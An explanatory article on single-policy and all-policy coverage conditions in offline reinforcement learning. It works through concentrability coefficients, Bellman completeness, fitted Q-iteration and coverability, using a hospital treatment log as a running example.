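# Single-policy and all-policy coverage in offline reinforcement learning, and why the difference matters for safety

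## What does it mean for logged data to cover one policy or every policy?

Offline reinforcement learning is machine learning that learns how to act from a fixed record of past decisions and their outcomes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, observes the rewards that follow and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In a simulator or a board game, bad trials waste little more than computing time. When the trials involve patients or students, bad ones can do real damage, especially early on, when the program knows least. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of the theory, give adaptive clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as cases where an accurate simulator of people is hard to build, so the only environment available is the real one. Records usually exist in these settings, and an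 offline learner has to work from them without being able to add to them.

Logged data contain information only about what somebody did. If no doctor ever prescribed a drug, we can't learn from prescription records how well it works unless we make some further assumption that links it to drugs doctors did prescribe. Theorists express this limit as a coverage condition, which compares the situations and actions in the data with those that a given policy, or way of acting, would produce. All-policy coverage requires the data to cover every policy the learner might choose, while the weaker single-policy condition requires them to cover only one good policy. Much of what we can guarantee about the learned policy depends on which condition holds.

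### The decision process and the log

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in a state s, the decision-maker takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a), and the next state s′ is drawn from a probability distribution P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action. In medicine, the state might be a patient's current condition, the action a treatment, and the reward a measure of recovery. A policy π is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state, written π(a | s). The logging policy is the rule, or mixture of rules, used to choose the actions in the data.

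A policy's quality is its expected discounted return,

J(π) = E_π[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where E_π is the average over runs under π and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function gives the same quantity for a run that begins with a particular state and action and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = E_π[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ].

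Most methods find Q^π through the Bellman update, which takes any guess f at the value function and returns a new one:

(T^π f)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ f(s′, π) ].

Here f(s′, π) is f averaged over the actions that π takes in s′. The update replaces part of the guess with one real reward and keeps the discounted guess for all later rewards. Q^π is the only function that the update leaves unchanged, and each exact application multiplies the largest error by at most γ. A second version of the update uses the best next action instead of the average over π's next actions, and its fixed point is the optimal policy's value function.

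Coverage needs one more object, the occupancy. It records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted like later rewards:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr_π(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the values of d^π add up to one, so d^π is a probability distribution. The corresponding distribution for the data is d^D. An offline dataset is a list of n transitions (s, a, r, s′) with state-action pairs drawn from d^D.

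Theorists usually assume that these transitions are independent draws, which Jiang and Xie describe as a simplification. In hospital records, for example, successive entries for one patient depend on each other. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, distinguishes independent draws, which can include states that nothing earlier in the data led to, from data collected by running a logging policy, which consist of complete trajectories.

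The occupancy also depends on the objective. Some problems drop the discount and maximize average reward per step over an unlimited run. The natural occupancy is then the stationary distribution, which is the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) shows with hard examples that, under its conditions, data covering the target policy's stationary distribution are not enough for learning. A policy may pass through some states only on the way to its long-run routine, and the discounted occupancy counts those states but the stationary distribution gives them no weight.

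### The coverage coefficient

For a policy π, the coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the policy's occupancy and the data's:

C_π = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a).

By convention, 0/0 is zero and a positive number divided by zero is infinity, so C_π is infinite if the policy visits any state-action pair that has zero probability under the data distribution. C_π is always at least 1 because both distributions sum to one, and it equals 1 when they are identical.

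A small medical log makes the numbers concrete. A hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same condition, each of whom received one treatment, after which the case closed. Doctors gave treatment A to 800 patients, treatment B to 100, and each of twenty rare treatments to 5. The true success rates, which the hospital does not know, are 0.70 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.50 for every rare treatment. There is a single state and a single decision, so a policy that always prescribes one treatment has an occupancy of 1 on that treatment, and its coefficient is one divided by the treatment's share of the log. (Strictly, d^D is the distribution behind the log. The example takes the observed shares as that distribution.)

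| Policy | Patients in the log | True success rate | C_π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 800 | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| Always B | 100 | 0.75 | 10 |
| Always one particular rare treatment | 5 | 0.50 | 200 |

An estimate's mean squared error under the policy is at most C_π times its mean squared error under the data, because no state-action pair weighs more than C_π times as much in the first average as in the second. Suppose the hospital's estimated success rates have a mean squared error of 0.0001 over the log. The root-mean-square error is then at most about 0.011 for always giving A, 0.03 for always giving B, and 0.14 for always giving a rare treatment. The estimates can therefore be very accurate on average over the log and still be seriously wrong about a treatment that only five patients received.

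Single-policy coverage means that C_π is bounded for one policy, and all-policy coverage means that it is bounded for every policy in the class the learner may choose from. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) compares the two, writing C^π for a given policy and the maximum of C^π over all policies. In the hospital example, the single-policy coefficient for the best treatment is 10. The all-policy coefficient is 200, and the twenty treatments with that coefficient are also the worst ones available. If the list of options also included a treatment that no patient received, the all-policy coefficient would be infinite, but the coefficients for A and B would not change.

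The coefficient depends on proportions, so a log of a million patients with the same mix of treatments has the same coefficients. The number of patients, n, is a separate quantity. In a one-decision problem like this one, n/C_π is the number of patients who received the treatment that π chooses, so 1,000/10 gives the 100 patients on B.

All-policy coverage also depends on the policy class. If the hospital removes the rare treatments from the list before learning starts, the same 1,000 records have an all-policy coefficient of 10. The class can also include randomized policies. A policy that picks uniformly among all 22 treatments has a coefficient of about 9.1, slightly lower than always B, because it gives each rare treatment to only about 1 in 22 patients. It would also cure only about 52% of patients. A low coefficient means that the data can support a judgement about the policy, whether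 favourable or unfavourable.

With more than one state, an action's overall share of the log is no longer enough to tell whether a policy is covered. Suppose half of the patients were severely ill and doctors gave B only to the mildly ill. B still makes up a tenth of the log, but the policy of always giving B now has an infinite coefficient because it would give B to severely ill patients, which never happens in the log. The policy of giving B to the mildly ill and A to the severely ill is still covered.

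In most papers the single policy is an optimal one. For example, *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) assumes that the coefficient for an optimal policy is bounded and that the learner knows the bound. Rashidinejad and colleagues also state their results for the optimal policy, but note that any competing policy could take its place. The policy in this role is the comparator, and the guarantee bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of it. *Exploiting Action Impact Regularity and Exogenous State Variables for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that nobody knows the optimal policy in advance, so it is hard to design data collection to cover it or to check afterwards whether the data do.

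Rashidinejad and colleagues use the single-policy coefficient to place datasets between two extremes. At one extreme, a coefficient of 1 for the optimal policy means an expert produced the log, and a learner can do well by imitation. At the other are exploratory logs, in which every state-action pair has probability at least μ_min > 0, so no policy's coefficient exceeds 1/μ_min. The hospital's log falls between the two, with mostly one decent treatment, a fair amount of a better one, and small numbers of others. Choosing the treatment with the highest observed success rate is risky on such a log, because a rare treatment can look good on five patients by luck. Single-policy guarantees instead rely on pessimism, which means choosing the policy with the highest lower confidence bound.

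### Concentrability, coverage, coverability

The older name for the coefficient is "concentrability", and much of the technical literature still uses it. It is the same idea as coverage and describes a dataset in relation to a policy or a class of policies, but papers differ on which of the two they mean by the word alone. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define the concentrability coefficient with a maximum over all policies in the class, so they use "concentrability" for the all-policy condition. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, uses "the concentrability coefficient" for how well the data cover one target policy. For the hospital's log, the first definition gives 200, and the second gives 10 when the target policy is always B. Readers can tell which meaning a paper uses by checking whether its definition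 takes a maximum over policies.

Other authors use an adjective to distinguish the two kinds of coverage. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022) write "all-policy concentrability" and "single-policy concentrability" in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, and Rashidinejad and colleagues call the all-policy version "uniform". *Exploiting Action Impact Regularity and Exogenous State Variables for Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses the term "concentration coefficient" for the all-policy version.

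Xie and colleagues introduced "coverability" to mean the smallest all-policy coefficient that any data distribution could achieve. Unlike coverage, it depends only on the environment and the policy class. *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* (2024) likewise treats it as a structural parameter of the decision process. Buying records from a second clinic would change the coverage of the hospital's data but not the coverability of its problem. People sometimes use "coverability" loosely to mean that a dataset has good coverage, so readers have to infer the meaning from context.

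### Why states and actions are enough

C_π compares how often a policy and a dataset visit individual state-action pairs. An older, more direct approach compares whole trajectories, and the two approaches differ greatly when decisions are made in sequence.

The direct approach is importance sampling, a method for off-policy evaluation, that is, for estimating how well one policy would do from data that another policy produced. It takes each logged trajectory of H steps and multiplies its return by a weight,

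w = π(a₀ | s₀)/π_D(a₀ | s₀) × … × π(a_{H−1} | s_{H−1})/π_D(a_{H−1} | s_{H−1}),

where π_D is the logging policy. Trajectories that the target policy would produce more often than the logging policy did count for more, and the others for less. The weighted average is correct in expectation provided that the logging policy gave some probability to every action the target policy might take. With one decision per patient the method is sound and simple. To evaluate always B, it gives weight 10 to the patients on B and zero to everyone else, and the average over 1,000 patients works out as the success rate among the 100 who received B. Jiang and Xie note that industrial systems for one-step decisions use this framework.

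With many steps the weights multiply. If no single ratio π/π_D exceeds C_A, the product can still reach C_A to the power H, and the number of trajectories that the standard guarantee asks for grows in proportion to it:

n = O( C_A^H · V_max² · log(1/δ) / ε² ),

for an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, where V_max is the largest possible return. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon, and they illustrate it with about the simplest problem there is. There is one state, which always leads back to itself, and there are two actions, which the logging policy picks by coin flip. The target policy always takes the first action.

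If the process runs for 20 steps, a logged trajectory matches the target policy only when all 20 coin flips pick the target policy's action, which has a probability of 1 in 2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. A matching trajectory gets a weight of 1,048,576, and every other trajectory gets zero. A log of 1,000 trajectories has roughly a one in a thousand chance of containing a match. Without a match, the estimate is zero. With one, it is more than a thousand times the matching trajectory's return. The estimator is unbiased, but both estimates are useless.

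Yet the log contains plenty of relevant information. Its 1,000 trajectories contain 20,000 decisions, and about 10,000 of them take the first action in the only state. We can estimate the target policy's value by averaging the rewards of those 10,000 decisions and summing that average over twenty steps. The coverage coefficient C_π is 2, whatever the horizon, because the target policy puts all of its occupancy on one state-action pair and the data put half of theirs on it.

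Covering states and actions is generally a weaker requirement than covering trajectories. If no trajectory is more than K times as likely under π as under the logging policy, the same bound holds for every state-action pair at every step, because the probability of reaching a pair is the sum of the probabilities of the trajectories that pass through it. The converse is false, as the coin-flip log shows. The weaker condition is usable because of the Markov property. Different histories that reach the same state have the same future from there on, so a learner can combine pieces of different patients' trajectories into one that no single patient went through. This reasoning fails when the recorded state leaves out something that affects what happens next. Importance sampling doesn't use states in this way, so, as Jiang and Xie point out, it applies directly to partially observed problems. It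 also works well when the target policy stays very close to the logging policy. If the ratio at each step never exceeds 1.05, the weight after twenty steps is at most about 2.7.

### What the learner's function class must contain

Coverage is a condition on the data. When there are too many states to treat separately, a learner has to pick its estimates from a class of functions F, such as the linear functions of a set of features or the functions a neural network of a given shape can represent. The guarantees then need conditions on F as well.

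The milder condition is realizability, which requires the function class F to contain the function the learner is after, such as Q^π. Realizability also has stronger and weaker forms. Che's "all-policy" realizability requires F to contain the value function of every policy. Despite its name, this is a condition on the function class and is unrelated to all-policy coverage of the data.

Realizability and enough well-spread data suffice in ordinary supervised learning, but reinforcement learning can fail badly even with both. Fitted-Q evaluation, a basic method, starts from an arbitrary guess and repeatedly fits a new member of F to the rewards plus the discounted previous guess. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showing that this method can diverge even with infinite data, exact fitting and a one-parameter linear class that contains Q^π.

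A two-state example shows how. States 1 and 2 both lead to state 2, and every reward is zero. There is only one action, so there is only one policy, and its true value is zero everywhere. Suppose F consists of the functions that assign θ to state 1 and 2θ to state 2, for any number θ. F then contains the true value function, at θ = 0. Starting from θ = 1, the Bellman update gives both states the value 2γ, but no function in F gives both states the same non-zero value. The learner therefore picks the closest fit, which is θ = 6γ/5 when the two states have equal amounts of data. For γ = 0.9 that is 1.08, which is further from the truth than the starting point. Each round multiplies θ by 1.08, so after a hundred rounds it has passed 2,000. Poor coverage doesn't cause this failure, since C_π is 1.8 for a process that starts in state 1.

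Bellman completeness rules this out. It requires that the Bellman update of any function in F also lie in F:

T^π f ∈ F for every f ∈ F.

The class then contains the correct answer to every regression in the sequence. For a finite class, completeness implies realizability, and it is generally the stronger assumption. Che stresses, as do Jiang and Xie, that enlarging the class can destroy completeness. In the two-state example, the class that contains only the zero function is complete. Adding the other values of θ breaks completeness, and adding all remaining functions on the two states restores it. Using a richer model, the usual remedy for a poor fit, can therefore make matters worse.

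These problems don't arise with the hospital's log because it involves only a single decision. There is no later value to discount, so the Bellman update of any function is just the reward function, and completeness and realizability become the same condition.

### Finer coefficients

C_π is a worst-case measure in two ways. It is the largest ratio over all state-action pairs, and it treats each pair as a separate unknown, as if the outcome of one treatment carried no information about any other.

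Replacing the largest ratio with an average deals with the former. Jiang and Xie give the coefficient E_{d^D}[(d^π/d^D)²], which is the ratio averaged over the policy's own visits and so never exceeds C_π. For one-step problems with many contexts, *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines policy-specific coverage as the average over contexts of one divided by the logging probability of the policy's action. For a deterministic policy, this equals Jiang and Xie's coefficient. Suppose that half of the patients come from a clinic that gave B to one patient in ten, and half from a clinic that gave it to one in two. Always B then has a C_π of 10 and an average coefficient of (10 + 2)/2 = 6. Both measures are still infinite if the policy's action never occurs in some context that has positive probability.

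Lee and colleagues also narrow the all-policy version. For each context, they consider only the actions that some function in F would rank first, and take the rarest of these. If no function in the hospital's class ranks a rare treatment first, the all-policy coefficient for its log is 10 instead of 200 for the same data.

Larger savings come from the structure of F. The quantity that a value-function method controls on the data is the Bellman error, f − T^π f, which is zero everywhere for the true value function. The data only need to reveal the Bellman errors that functions in F can have, so a coefficient can compare the two distributions on those errors alone:

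C_π^sq = max over f ∈ F of E_{d^π}[(f − T^π f)²] / E_{d^D}[(f − T^π f)²].

An even smaller coefficient is available to someone who wants only the policy's overall return. The error in an estimate of J(π) equals the plain average of the Bellman error over d^π, divided by 1 − γ, and in a plain average positive and negative errors cancel. Moving the square outside the average gives

C_π^avg = max over f ∈ F of (E_{d^π}[f − T^π f])² / E_{d^D}[(f − T^π f)²].

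When F is linear in a feature vector φ(s, a) and Bellman-complete, both have a geometric reading. Write Σ_D for the average of φφᵀ over the data. To keep C_π^sq small, the data must vary in every feature direction that the policy uses. For C_π^avg one direction is enough, the policy's mean feature vector, and the coefficient is at most

E_{d^π}[φ]ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ E_{d^π}[φ].

Suppose a doctor makes one decision, the dose, and the expected outcome is a straight line in the dose, so that φ = (1, dose). Half of the logged patients received dose 0 and half received dose 2. Always giving dose 1 has an infinite C_π because no logged patient received it, but its feature-based coefficient is 1 because two well-measured points determine the line between them. Always giving dose 4 has a feature-based coefficient of 10 because the line must be extrapolated well past the data. The two refined coefficients, C_π^avg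 and C_π^sq, are equal for policies that give a single dose but can differ for policies that mix doses. Flipping a coin between dose 0 and dose 4 gives a C_π^avg of 2 and a C_π^sq of about 5.2. Data with a small C_π^avg support a reliable estimate of the policy's average outcome, but Jiang and Xie warn that they guarantee nothing more and that the estimated value function may have the wrong shape. Someone who cares about outcomes for the patients on dose 4 needs to check C_π^sq, the larger coefficient.

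Some papers define coverage without reference to a policy and require the data to vary in every direction. Che calls this condition feature coverage. It requires the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D, which measures the spread of the data in the direction where they vary least, to stay above some positive constant. For feature vectors of length at most 1, the inverse of that eigenvalue bounds both refined coefficients for every policy. If each of the hospital's 22 treatments has its own feature, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.005, a rare treatment's share of the data. Its inverse is again 200, because features help only when data on one treatment also give information about another.

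That link is an assumption, and the logged data may not be enough to test it. The coefficient of 1 for dose 1 depends entirely on the straight line. If the drug is harmful at intermediate doses and harmless at 0 and 2, the records are the same and the coefficient is still 1, but the estimate for dose 1 is wrong however many patients the log contains.

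## What can be guaranteed when the data cover every policy?

The oldest guarantee in offline reinforcement learning requires Bellman completeness and data that cover every candidate policy. The learner estimates each policy's return and picks the policy with the highest estimate. Given enough data, that policy performs nearly as well as the best candidate. *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes all-policy coverage as the common assumption of earlier work.

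### From errors on the data to lost return

Take a policy π and any guess f at its value function. Averaging f over the starting states, and over the actions π takes there, gives an estimate of π's return, written J_f(π). As the previous section mentioned, the error in this estimate is the average Bellman error under d^π, divided by 1 − γ. Jiang and Xie start from this identity:

J_f(π) − J(π) = E_{d^π}[ f − T^π f ] / (1 − γ).

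The proof follows a run under π. At step t the Bellman error is, on average, f(s_t, a_t) − r_t − γ f(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}). The occupancy gives step t the weight (1 − γ)γ^t, so after division by 1 − γ the right-hand side is the average of

Σ_t γ^t f(s_t, a_t) − Σ_t γ^{t+1} f(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) − Σ_t γ^t r_t.

The first two sums cancel except for f(s₀, a₀), which averages to J_f(π), and the rewards average to J(π).

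We can check this on the two-state process from the previous section, in which both states lead to state 2 and every reward is zero. Let γ be 0.9, and let the guess be 1 for state 1 and 2 for state 2. The Bellman error is then 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 in state 1 and 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 in state 2. A run that starts in state 1 has occupancy 0.1 there and 0.9 in state 2, so the average Bellman error is 0.1. Dividing by 1 − γ gives 1, which is the difference between the guess for state 1 and its true value of zero.

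The learner can't measure Bellman error under d^π, because the log follows d^D. Coverage makes the conversion possible:

|E_{d^π}[f − T^π f]| ≤ √E_{d^π}[(f − T^π f)²] ≤ √C_π · √E_{d^D}[(f − T^π f)²].

The first inequality holds because an average never exceeds the root-mean-square. The second follows from taking square roots in the previous section's bound on mean squared error.

The learner must still make the Bellman error small on the data. This is difficult because the log contains only one next state for each transition, while T^π f averages over all possible next states. If the learner minimizes the average of (f(s, a) − r − γ f(s′, π))², then even with infinite data, that average equals the squared Bellman error plus γ² times the variance of f(s′, π) across next states. The extra term depends on f, so the minimization favours functions that vary little across possible next states,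 whether or not they are accurate. Two independent next states from the same state and action would remove the bias, but only a simulator can supply them.

Jiang and Xie credit the standard repair to Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2007), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*. For each candidate f, the learner fits a second function g to the targets r + γ f(s′, π) and subtracts g's loss from f's. The best possible g is T^π f, and its remaining loss is exactly the unwanted variance. The subtraction works only if the class that g comes from contains T^π f. If the learner uses F for both functions, this condition is Bellman completeness. For a finite class of |F| functions, the chosen function f̂ then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

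E_{d^D}[(f̂ − T^π f̂)²] ≲ V_max² log(|F|/δ) / n,

where ≲ leaves out a constant factor. Combining this with the conversion and the identity gives an error bound for one policy's estimated return, Ĵ(π):

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ (V_max/(1 − γ)) · √( C_π log(|F|/δ) / n ).

Now let the learner compute Ĵ for every policy in a class Π and output the policy π̂ with the highest estimate. Against a comparator π_cp, the lost return splits into three parts:

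J(π_cp) − J(π̂) = [J(π_cp) − Ĵ(π_cp)] + [Ĵ(π_cp) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket can't be positive, because π̂ has the highest estimate. The other two are estimation errors, one for the comparator and one for whichever policy the data happened to favour. Since nobody knows in advance which policy that will be, the proof bounds the error for all of them at once:

J(π_cp) − J(π̂) ≲ (V_max/(1 − γ)) · √( max_{π∈Π} C_π · log(|F||Π|/δ) / n ).

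Halving the guaranteed loss takes four times as much data, and the amount of data needed is proportional to the worst coefficient in the class. The number of candidate policies matters much less in itself, because the amount needed grows only with its logarithm.

Hoeffding's inequality is a standard bound on how far an average of independent outcomes strays from its mean. It implies that about 1,360 patients per treatment is enough for the hospital to estimate all 22 success rates to within 0.05 with 95% probability. The treatment with the highest estimate would then have a true success rate at most 0.10 below that of the best treatment. But only one patient in 200 receives each rare treatment, so the hospital would need a log of about 270,000 patients to have that many for every treatment. If it excluded the rare treatments before learning, about 880 patients on each remaining treatment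 would be enough, and a log of about 8,800 patients would include that many.

### Fitted Q-iteration

A learner can check 22 treatments one at a time. With ten states and 22 treatments there are already more than 26 trillion deterministic policies. Fitted Q-iteration avoids the enumeration by approximating the optimal value function, Q*, directly. It resembles the fitted-Q evaluation of the previous section, except that it uses the best next action in place of the action a given policy would take:

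1. Choose any starting function f₀ in F.
2. In round k, give each logged transition (s, a, r, s′) the target r + γ max_{a′} f_{k−1}(s′, a′).
3. Let f_k be the function in F with the smallest mean squared distance from these targets.
4. After the last round, output the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest value of f_k in each state.

Every round uses the same log. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) points out that DQN, a widely used deep-learning algorithm, is close to a neural-network version of this procedure when it runs on logged data and updates its targets slowly. The procedure needs no separate list of policies, because each function in F has a greedy policy, and these policies form the class Π.

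Chen and Jiang prove that, with F finite and complete under the best-action update, a sample of size

n = O( C ln(|F|/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴) )

is enough to bring the loss below εV_max with probability at least 1 − δ, if the rounds continue indefinitely. Here C is an all-policy coefficient. Stopping after k rounds adds at most 2γ^k V_max/(1 − γ), which for γ = 0.9 falls below 1% of V_max at round 73. The functions f_k need not settle down. They may go on oscillating, and the bound holds for the last one all the same.

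The required sample size grows steeply with the horizon. Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10,000, compared with 100 for the policy-by-policy method above. Chen and Jiang's proof first bounds the distance between f_k and Q*, which introduces one factor of 1/(1 − γ), and then bounds the loss from acting greedily on an inaccurate f_k, which introduces another. Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos (2010) found that errors in later rounds contribute more to the final loss. Each update discounts earlier errors by γ, so at γ = 0.9 an error made 22 rounds before the end has about a tenth of the effect of one made in the last round.

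### Why the learned policy needs coverage too

The identity for J_f(π) also explains why it isn't enough to cover the optimal policy, π*. Let f be the learned function, π_f its greedy policy and T the update that uses the best next action. For π_f the best next action under f is the one the policy takes, so T and T^π coincide, and

J_f(π_f) − J(π_f) = E_{d^{π_f}}[f − Tf] / (1 − γ).

For π*, the update with the best action is at least as large as the update with π*'s own action, so

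J(π*) − J_f(π*) ≤ E_{d^{π*}}[Tf − f] / (1 − γ).

Greedy actions maximize f, which means that J_f(π*) is at most J_f(π_f). Adding the two lines gives

J(π*) − J(π_f) ≤ ( E_{d^{π*}}[Tf − f] + E_{d^{π_f}}[f − Tf] ) / (1 − γ).

The learner loses return if f is too low along the path of the optimal policy π*, or too high along the path of the learned policy π_f. Jiang and Xie regard coverage of π* as unavoidable, since a learner can't learn good behaviour from data that contain no information about it. Assuming coverage of π_f is harder to justify, because π_f depends on the random draw of the data and chooses actions where f is high, including where f is high by mistake. To assume that the data cover π_f is therefore to assume something about the outcome of learning. The analysis instead requires coverage of the greedy policy of every function in F, because the learned policy has to be one of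 these.

Chen and Jiang's C is stricter still. It bounds the ratio at every time step and for every policy, including policies that change their rule from one step to the next. The algorithm never outputs such a policy, but the analysis includes them because each f_k is fitted to f_{k−1}. Tracing an error back through the rounds therefore means following a run in which a different function determines the action at each step. Bounding the ratio at every step can by itself make the coefficient much larger. In the two-state process with γ = 0.9, data distributed exactly like the occupancy have a C_π of 1. But every run is in state 1 at step 0, and that state makes up only a tenth of those data, so the step-by-step coefficient is 10.

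Older bounds used the largest error over all states, whereas regression controls an average error. Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, replaced the largest error with weighted averages. The resulting bound contains an early version of the coefficient, a "concentration coefficient" for the distributions of future states. *Tutorial notes on Sampling Based Fitted Dynamic Programming* gives two such conditions. The stricter one requires that P(s′ | s, a) never exceed C times the weight μ(s′) that the sampling distribution gives to the next state. This condition does not involve policies, and it fails if μ is uniform and movement through a continuous space is deterministic, because all the probability is then on one point. The milder condition bounds only a discounted average over future steps, for every possible sequence of actions.

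*Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) derived bounds for a finite number of samples, but assumed a simulator that can generate transitions on request. Antos and colleagues worked from a single trajectory of one fixed policy, which is much closer to a real log. Their bound depends on both coverage and the trajectory's mixing rate, which is roughly how quickly later states stop depending on earlier ones. *Fitted Q-iteration in continuous action-space MDPs* (2007), by the same three authors, extended the approach to continuous actions by replacing the greedy choice with a search over a restricted set of policies.

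Chen and Jiang's version is simpler and assumes independent transitions and finite function classes. Its error falls as n^(−1/2), compared with n^(−1/4) in the two earlier papers on fitted value iteration and Bellman-residual minimization, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as much data instead of 10,000 times. Part of the tradeoff is the restriction to finite classes, which the earlier papers did not need.

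### What goes wrong without completeness

Good coverage can't replace Bellman completeness, as the two-state process showed. *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) presented that example, which goes further than an earlier one by Bertsekas. In Bertsekas's example, the method settles on a poor answer even though the function class contains a good one.

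With equal amounts of data on both states, each round multiplies θ by 6γ/5, so the method diverges when γ exceeds 5/6. This happens because the least-squares fit enlarges the largest error by more than the Bellman update shrinks it. The true values are zero, so the guess (1, 2) has a largest error of 2. For γ = 0.9, the exact Bellman update turns this guess into (1.8, 1.8), which multiplies the largest error by 0.9. Least squares then picks the closest function in the class, (1.08, 2.16), which multiplies the largest error by 1.2. Each round therefore increases the largest error by 8%.

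The derivation of the guarantee fails before it uses coverage. The fitted function misses its target by 0.72 in state 1 and by 0.36 in state 2, and more data won't close either gap. Coverage still bounds the error under the policy in terms of the error on the data, but the error on the data grows every round.

Whether the method diverges depends on the mix of data. If a share p of the data comes from state 1, each round multiplies θ by γ(4 − 2p)/(4 − 3p). At γ = 0.9, the method diverges once p exceeds one third. Data that match the process's occupancy have p = 0.1 and a multiplier of about 0.92, so θ shrinks to the correct value of zero. A modest mismatch between the data and the policy can therefore make a convergent method diverge.

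Completeness may also hold only approximately. Chen and Jiang measure the violation, ε_F, by the largest mean squared distance, on the data, between the update of a function in F and the closest function in F. Munos and Szepesvári call a similar quantity the inherent Bellman residual. In Chen and Jiang's bound, the violation adds a term 2√(C ε_F)/(1 − γ)², which doesn't shrink with n, so the coefficient C multiplies the modelling error as well as the sampling error. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no return can exceed 10. A root-mean-square violation of 0.01 then adds 2 to the bound when C is 1, about 6 when C is 10, and about 28 when C is 200. In the last case the bound exceeds the largest possible return, so it guarantees nothing, however long the log is.

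A learner with stronger prior knowledge, such as a finite list of candidate models of the environment that includes the true one, can satisfy completeness without assuming it separately. Chen and Jiang let F contain the optimal value function of every candidate and let g range over the updates of those functions under every candidate. All the conditions then hold by construction, and the required sample grows with C and the logarithm of the number of models. They call the algorithm information-theoretic, meaning that the data contain enough information but there is no guarantee on computing time. For learners that start from value functions alone, they conjectured that realizability would not be enough even with a small C. Che lists a 2022 result by Foster and colleagues, consistent with this conjecture, that all-policy coverage with a class containing every policy's value function does not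 suffice in general.

### Choosing by best estimate from the hospital's log

Completeness is not an obstacle in the hospital's one-decision problem, so any failure must come from insufficient coverage. The methods above all reduce to estimating each action's average reward and choosing the action with the highest estimate, as Jiang and Xie note for problems with one state.

Each rare treatment truly succeeds half the time, and the log has five patients on it. The chance of four or more successes in five is 6/32, or 18.75%. The chance that at least one of the twenty rare treatments does that well is

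1 − 0.8125^20 ≈ 98.4%.

There is a 47% chance that at least one of the rare treatments shows five successes out of five. Treatment B has a true success rate of 0.75, and its observed rate over 100 patients falls below 0.80 about 85% of the time. Treatment A's observed rate, over 800 patients, is almost always within a few points of 0.70. A learner that picks the treatment with the highest observed rate therefore chooses a rare one more than 90% of the time.

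The learner's choice cures about 52% of patients on average, including the times it picks B, which is no better than choosing a treatment at random from the list. The doctors whose decisions are in the log cured 68.5%. When the learner picks a rare treatment, its estimate of its own performance would also be far too high, because that treatment has a success rate of 80% or 100% in the log but a true rate of 50%.

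The inequality for greedy policies shows which estimate causes the loss. Suppose B's observed rate is exactly right and the winner is a rare treatment with four successes in five, an observed rate of 0.80 against a true rate of 0.50. The estimate for the optimal policy adds nothing to the bound, so the entire bound of 0.30 comes from overestimating the chosen policy. The actual loss is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25.

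A larger log with the same proportions would solve the problem. With 10,000 patients, 50 would have received each rare treatment, and the chance that any of these treatments outperforms B in the records would be below 1%. The coefficient would still be 200, but there would be enough data to compensate for it. More records in the same proportions would not help with a treatment that no patient received. The learner would have to use the value that its function class or starting guess assigned to that treatment, and if that value were high enough, the learner would choose the treatment.

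*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) objects to the all-policy condition with an even smaller example, a choice between two actions in which the log contains the good one many times. Finding a good policy should be easy there, but in the classical theory the policies that choose the bad action still determine C. The objection is fair about the information in the log, since the hospital's 900 patients on A and B are enough to identify a decent treatment, and a learner that compared lower confidence bounds could use them. But the large coefficient describes a real danger for a learner that compares plain estimates, because it is most likely to choose the treatments with the least data.

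## Can any dataset cover every policy?

The hospital's log has an all-policy coefficient of 200. A more balanced log would have a lower coefficient, but no log could get below 22. This floor is the coverability of the hospital's problem. For a policy class Π,

C_cov = min over μ of max over π ∈ Π and (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a),

where μ ranges over all data distributions. Xie and colleagues define it for runs of H steps, with a separate data distribution for each step, and take the largest ratio over the steps as well. The minimum includes distributions that only somebody who already knew the environment could design. A low coverability therefore means only that good data could exist, and the data actually available may be much worse.

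### Adding up what policies can reach

The definition asks for a search over all distributions, but Xie and colleagues prove that a simple sum gives the same number. For each state-action pair, take the highest probability with which any policy in the class reaches it, and add these up:

C_cov = max over h of Σ_(s,a) max over π ∈ Π of d_h^π(s, a),

where d_h^π is the distribution of the state-action pair at step h under π. They call the sum cumulative reachability.

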